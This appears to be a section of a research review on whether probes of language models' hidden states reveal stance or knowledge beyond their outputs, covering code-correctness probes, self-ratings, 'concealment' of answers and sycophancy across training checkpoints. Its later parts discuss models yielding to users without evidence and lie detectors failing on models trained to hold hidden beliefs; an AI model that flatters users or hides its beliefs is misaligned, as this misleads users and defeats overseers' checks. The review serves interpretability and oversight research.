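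Even a perfect result would fit the content reading, because a classifier could pass every part of the test by detecting only whether a text endorses a harmful claim, without measuring what the model accepts. For example, it would classify "Women are too emotional to lead. No." as harmless because the text rejects a harmful claim.

### Correct programs and easy problems

Programs allow a similar test, because several solutions to one problem share a topic and much of their vocabulary but differ in whether they work. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten solutions per problem and judge each with "Yes" or "No". They trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state just before this answer.

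For Qwen3-Coder, the probe predicted whether a program was correct with an average AUROC of 0.878 in the programming language it was trained on and 0.790 in another language. For gpt-oss, the average fell from 0.859 to 0.693. When the researchers compared only solutions to the same problem, every method they tested scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in both models in a programming language other than the training one.

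The probes had mostly learned which problems the model could solve. When the language stayed the same, a probe on the last token of the problem, before Qwen3-Coder had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.891. The probe that could use the finished program reached 0.886.

For example, suppose half the problems are easy and 90% of their solutions work, while the other half are hard and 10% of their solutions work. A probe that only detects whether a problem is easy will rank a random working program above a random faulty one if the working program comes from an easy problem and the faulty one from a hard problem. This happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. In another 18% of cases, both programs come from the same kind of problem, and the probe ranks them correctly half the time by chance. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the probe can't tell working solutions from faulty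 ones for the same problem.

A probe for political party could also gain accuracy from topic if one party tweets more about immigration and the other more about health care. Comparing only tweets on the same topic would show how much of its accuracy comes from the position each tweet takes.

Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, a program-correctness probe trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. The verdict-correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.480 in the same test, slightly worse than chance. The property that depended on the model's own judgement transferred worse than the property of the text, so stance scores may also transfer poorly.

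### Choices that helped a direction transfer

Training truth probes on statements and their opposites made them more accurate, but didn't always give their directions more influence on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along each truth direction to make the model label false Spanish translations as true. They measured success on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although the probes became more accurate on the translations.

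The difference of means was the most dependable way to build a direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, directions built this way changed the model's answers more than those from logistic regression or CCS in seven of eight conditions. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on code, the difference of means generally beat the first principal component on both HumanEval and BigCodeBench.

Whether averaging over the whole program or using only the last token worked better depended on the benchmark. With the difference of means and a neutral prompt, averaging identified the correct solution out of four in 71 to 77% of BigCodeBench tasks across the four models in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, compared with 48 to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64% for averaging.

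Directions also scored higher when the training and test prompts were of the same kind. On BigCodeBench, directions trained on the last token of prompts that asked about correctness scored 63 to 69% when the test prompts also asked about it. With neutral test prompts, the same kind of direction scored 37 to 55%. Training a direction on bare comments and then using it to score stance in a conversation involves a similar change.

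The training data mattered most on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy was 52% for directions trained on BigCodeBench, 35% for those trained on another benchmark and 22% for those trained on simple tasks written by a language model. Guessing gives 25%. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

Closely matched pairs didn't solve the problem. On BigCodeBench, directions trained on pairs that differed by one planted bug scored 83.3% on new pairs but 19.6% when used to choose among four candidates. Directions trained on ordinary correct and failed solutions scored 56.7% on the same task. Rewriting the faulty programs to vary their style made no difference. Like sentences that differ only by "not", these pairs remove many irrelevant cues, but a direction trained on them may capture a contrast that is too narrow for other texts.

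Campos and colleagues tried to improve transfer by restricting the probe to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace where copying the contents from one input to another also copies the model's answer. When the programming language changed, a probe for verdict correctness in Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.728 on a six-dimensional subspace, compared with 0.668 on the full hidden state. Probes on random subspaces of the same size did no better than the probe on the full hidden state.

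The method didn't help with gpt-oss. In some layers, copying the subspace produced the intended answer more than 90% of the time, but a probe on that subspace scored only 0.52 to 0.58 when the language changed. Part of the hidden state can therefore control an answer without showing whether the answer is right.

The choice of layer also has to suit the new task. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own solutions instead of the planted-bug pairs, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9% with the same training data. A researcher measuring stance could likewise choose the layer using a small set of labelled texts from the new task, provided those texts are left out of the final test.

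## Hidden-state scores set against the model's own answers

Even a direction that transfers well may reveal nothing new, because the model's output may contain the same information and is easier to read. The output includes the text of the answer and the logits, which are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. A stance score is useful only if it adds information beyond both. Three studies from 2026 compare hidden states with models' self-ratings, logits and earlier behaviour. None takes a direction from an outside dataset, but each provides a baseline for evaluating a stance score.

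### Directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares models' ratings of their own states with probe scores for the same states. The researchers tested eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The four concepts were wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). These are names for directions, and the researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. Sixty covered everyday subjects, and the other 40 covered subjects, such as a rejected application, that were meant to bring out a particular attitude.

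To build a direction, the researchers had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy, for example, and once to be sad. They averaged the hidden states over each response, subtracted one class mean from the other, and divided each entry of the difference by that entry's variance. This shrinks noisy entries but doesn't use one entry to cancel noise in another, as a classifier does. For each concept, they chose the layer that best separated 40 short texts expressing one attitude or the other.

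The directions came from single answers, so they had to transfer to be usable in the middle of a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi validated them in two ways. They first steered the models toward and away from each concept, then asked an outside model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which of the two resulting responses sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the intended response 63 to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, and its accuracy grew with steering strength in 30 of the 32 model-concept pairs. As with the party directions, this shows that a direction influences the text but doesn't establish that it measures the model's usual state.

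In the second test, the researchers added an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible" to a user's message within the conversations, let the model reply, then deleted the instruction and scored the reply. Replies scored higher after this kind of instruction than after the opposite one in all 32 combinations, significantly so in 31. The median difference ranged from 2.0 standard deviations for impulsivity to 6.7 for focus.

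Deleting the instruction keeps its words from raising the score. But the replies still differ, so the test supports the content reading, in which the direction detects happy-sounding text. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure expressed emotion. They argue that a self-rating would still be a poor measure if it didn't match even the emotion in the model's previous reply.

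### What the self-ratings measured

After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", or asked the equivalent question for another concept. They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if the model gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, its rating was 5.3.

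The ratings barely matched the probe scores for the preceding reply. Over ten turns, average ratings rose for all four concepts, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. After adjustment for these trends, the probe score explained only 1.0% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply barely improved the match.

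The match improved when the researchers measured the hidden state after the question, at the token where the answer begins, and the probe score explained 8.4% of the variation. But the question also shifted the score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so most of the shift seems to come from being asked for any number.

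The model also computes its rating from the hidden state at that token, so the probe may be detecting the number the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. A stance score taken just before an answer may likewise reflect only the upcoming answer.

When the researchers steered throughout the conversation and the question, ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. In Llama 3B, steering only the part before the question shifted the probe score for the last reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the ratings, except for focus, where it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering from the question onward produced 68 to 104%. The ratings therefore depended mainly on the hidden states during the question and answer, and much less on the earlier state that the researchers wanted to measure.

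Random directions also changed the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 of them for each concept in the two smallest Llama models, and the concept direction had a larger effect than any of the 20 in only four of the eight cases. In Llama 1B, more than half of the random directions changed the ratings for interest, focus and impulsivity more than the concept direction did.

The ratings were also not specific to their concepts. A rating was most closely associated with its own concept's probe in 9 of 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A separate test on the size of the associations found a slight preference for the right probe. A model's rating of itself was associated almost as closely with its rating of the user as with its rating of "the assistant", which is the model itself. Larger models separated themselves from the user better, but their ratings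 matched the earlier probe scores no better than smaller models' ratings did.

A mismatch between a probe and a self-report is weak evidence that a model is hiding something, because the self-report may be a bad measurement. To show that hidden states reveal information the model withholds, a researcher needs a better measure of how likely the model was to give each answer, and the logits provide one.

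### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B premises and asked it whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

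The model appears to know the answer and keep it to itself. To find where the information gets lost, we can follow it from the hidden state to the answer. Let h be the final hidden state, and let *a* and *b* be the stored vectors for the tokens YES and NO. The difference between their logits is the margin,

m = (*a* − *b*) · h.

If the model has to choose between the two tokens, it answers YES when the margin m is positive and NO when m is negative. The margin reduces the hidden state's many numbers to one, and the answer keeps only the sign of that number. Each step can lose information about validity but cannot add any.

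Most of the information about whether a conclusion was valid remained until the last step. The model's margin for YES over NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe or training. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2.0. All four answers are YES because every margin is above 0, even though the valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 makes all four answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold to the real margins from 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

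Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy reached 81.9%, while the margins stayed in broadly the same order. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and answer order, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.010 for a 4-billion one and 0.008 for an 8-billion one. That difference is what a researcher gains from access to hidden states. Some of what the probe detected wasn't logical reasoning, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. This is probably because many of the altered conclusions sound implausible on their own.

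The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe got 63.4% of these right, or about 52. But overall the probe was 95.0% accurate and the model 93.2%, so the probe must also have got about 30 questions wrong that the model answered correctly. The probe is therefore not reliably right when the two disagree.

When answers contain no useful information, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to find out why.

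| Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is in the wrong place. | Fit a new threshold |
| High | Near 0.5 | The output doesn't use the information. | Read the hidden states |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe finds nothing to recover. | None from probing |

They call the second case concealment, though it need not involve intent. Their clearest example of the third case was a task in which the 0.6-billion-parameter model read four to six moves on a grid and judged whether a claimed final position was correct. The probe reached only 0.581 and the margin 0.538. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so the hidden states held some information that the margin did not reflect.

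The margin can also be informative but reversed. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which is almost a perfect reversal. The model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each. This mix-up alone would make its answers contradict a good probe, without any hidden opinion.

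### Applying the logit baseline to opinions

Suppose a model answers "agree" to every political statement, but the logit of "agree" exceeds that of "disagree" by 3.2 for left-leaning statements and by 2.1 for right-leaning ones. The model's tendency to agree with everything explains the identical answers, while the logits show a left-leaning preference. A researcher who finds a left-leaning stance score and compares it only with the answers might mistakenly conclude that the model conceals its views.

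Unlike logic problems, opinions have no correct answers to show where the threshold belongs. Villuri and colleagues also reached 81.0% by placing the threshold at the median margin, which required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. With equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, the median in the example would be 2.65. A threshold there would count the model as agreeing with every left-leaning statement and rejecting every right-leaning one, so a modest preference would look like complete partisanship. Margins show which statements a model favours more, but not how many it accepts.

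Researchers can also underestimate the visible text as a baseline. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions in their own words and used hidden-state probes to predict which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these probes had an AUROC of 0.818 or 0.837, depending on how strictly judges marked the conclusions. Ten features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.970. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Toxicity scores from a long conversation need a similar comparison with the length and wording of the replies.

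### Predicting where a model gives way to a user

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much hidden states add to what a model's behaviour already shows about its sycophancy. Sycophancy here means giving way to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. The study covers 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

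Each trial starts with a short moral account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Disagreement raised the probability that the model Hermes-3 would change its verdict on the peanuts from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own chat version of the same base model, Llama-3.1 8B, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

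Huang and Cai repeated this for 240 accounts. For each one, they calculated the increase in the log-odds of a changed verdict after disagreement, compared with the neutral remark. They call these 240 values an item map. It shows which questions a model changes its verdict on after disagreement, rather than how often it does so on average.

The researchers then used earlier checkpoints to predict the item map of a released model. They fitted three predictions on four fifths of the accounts and measured the squared errors on the rest:

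- E₁: the error using only the earlier checkpoint's verdicts without pressure
- E₂: the error after adding the earlier checkpoint's own item map
- E₃: the error after also adding its hidden states.

The verdicts enter as probabilities and log-odds, so the baseline already includes the logits. The added value of the hidden states is

D = (E₂ − E₃) / E₁.

If the three errors are 100, 60 and 42, the item map removes 40% of the original error and the hidden states remove another 18%, so D is 0.18.

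The table gives D for OLMo-3, a family of open models with an Instruct version for ordinary chat and a Think version for longer reasoning. The two versions share a base model but differ in their later training.

| Source of the hidden states | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| The other version | at most 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Instruct version after training on example replies | 0.22 | 0.10 |
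| Same version after preference training (DPO) | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

In models built on Llama-3.1 8B, the base model's hidden states added 0.18 and those of a differently trained version added 0.11.

Hidden states added least at the DPO stage because behaviour already predicted so well there. Across six released models, the item map from the DPO checkpoint alone removed 85 to 98% of the error left by the unpressured verdicts. In the 7B models, the hidden states removed about a quarter of the small error that remained. D can therefore be low because little error remains to be removed, even when the hidden states are informative.

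The researchers also ran the prediction with hidden states from eight unrelated models, and these improved it too. After dropping the highest and lowest values, the largest gain was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the released model. An unrelated model's hidden states can't contain OLMo-3's attitudes, so this gain probably comes from the accounts themselves, for instance from how ambiguous they are. The gain of 0.22 from the 7B Instruct checkpoint and the gains from the other 32B version were clearly above the range for unrelated models. The gains from the base models were less certain, because their margins of error reached that range.

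A stance score would probably do less well than these figures suggest. Huang and Cai trained their readout on the released model's item map, which is the behaviour it had to predict, and tested it on other accounts. A direction trained on toxic comments or politicians' tweets isn't trained on the behaviour it has to predict. The earlier checkpoint and the released model also did the same kind of trial, so the prediction didn't have to carry over to a new task.

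### A prediction test for internal stance

By the same logic, a test for any claim of internal stance is whether adding the stance score improves a prediction of later behaviour that already uses the model's answers and logits. Liu and colleagues predicted changes in uncertainty from layer profiles alone, so their result doesn't show how well the outputs would have predicted those changes.

A test of a political direction could start with 240 neutral policy questions. For each question, the researcher records the model's answer, the margin between "yes" and "no", and the stance score at the end of the question. In separate conversations, the model writes an essay on each topic, and independent raters judge its slant. The researcher then predicts the slant in two ways, first from the answers and margins alone and then with the stance score added, and compares the errors on questions that were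 not used to fit either prediction.

If the score doesn't reduce the error, it may still measure a real tendency, but one that is easier to measure from the outputs. If it does, the score may only reflect topics on which every model writes slanted essays. Scores from random directions and from unrelated models would show how large that effect is.

This design tests whether the score predicts how a model's answers differ between questions. A claim that one model leans further left than another is about their average answers, and comparing two or three models can't show that the score predicts those averages. The two claims need separate evidence because Huang and Cai found that models with similar average sycophancy were often sycophantic on different questions. Testing the claim about averages would take many models, or many copies of one model fine-tuned to different degrees.

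### When training or pressure shapes the answers

A defender of stance scores could reply that comparing them with ordinary answers would miss their advantage. Developers train chat models to avoid insults and to decline to take sides in politics, and that training affects the logits as well as the text. A model that has learned to reply "I don't take sides" may give nearly equal logits to "agree" and "disagree" on every question, yet still represent a preference that affects which facts it puts first in an essay. Hidden states would then reveal a preference that neither the answers nor the logits show, and cases where outputs work well would provide little evidence about it.

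Some evidence fits this reply. Martorell and Bianchi cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's hidden states. Later hidden states showed signs that the model had detected the concept, even when the model denied this in its text. But they also cite a study that used classifiers trained on hidden states to check models' denials of sentience and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

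Pressure alone doesn't seem to give hidden states an advantage. In Huang and Cai's trials, the user openly pushed the model to change its verdict, and the checkpoints had undergone preference training by the DPO stage, but their hidden states still added at most 0.02. However, these models weren't trained to hide a preference, so the trials don't test the strongest case for using hidden states.

A gap between a probe and an answer also doesn't show that training has suppressed anything. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already tended to answer YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so this tendency doesn't have to come from training models to please people. Huang and Cai likewise found that most of their models deferred to users before any post-training.

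To test the reply properly, researchers need models whose hidden preference they know. They could fine-tune a model to lean left, train it to answer direct political questions neutrally, and then confirm that its essays still lean left. If the reply is right, a stance score should predict the slant of those essays better than the logits do. The closest existing evidence concerns facts and is discouraging. Cooney's lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, whether the detectors used hidden states or output probabilities.
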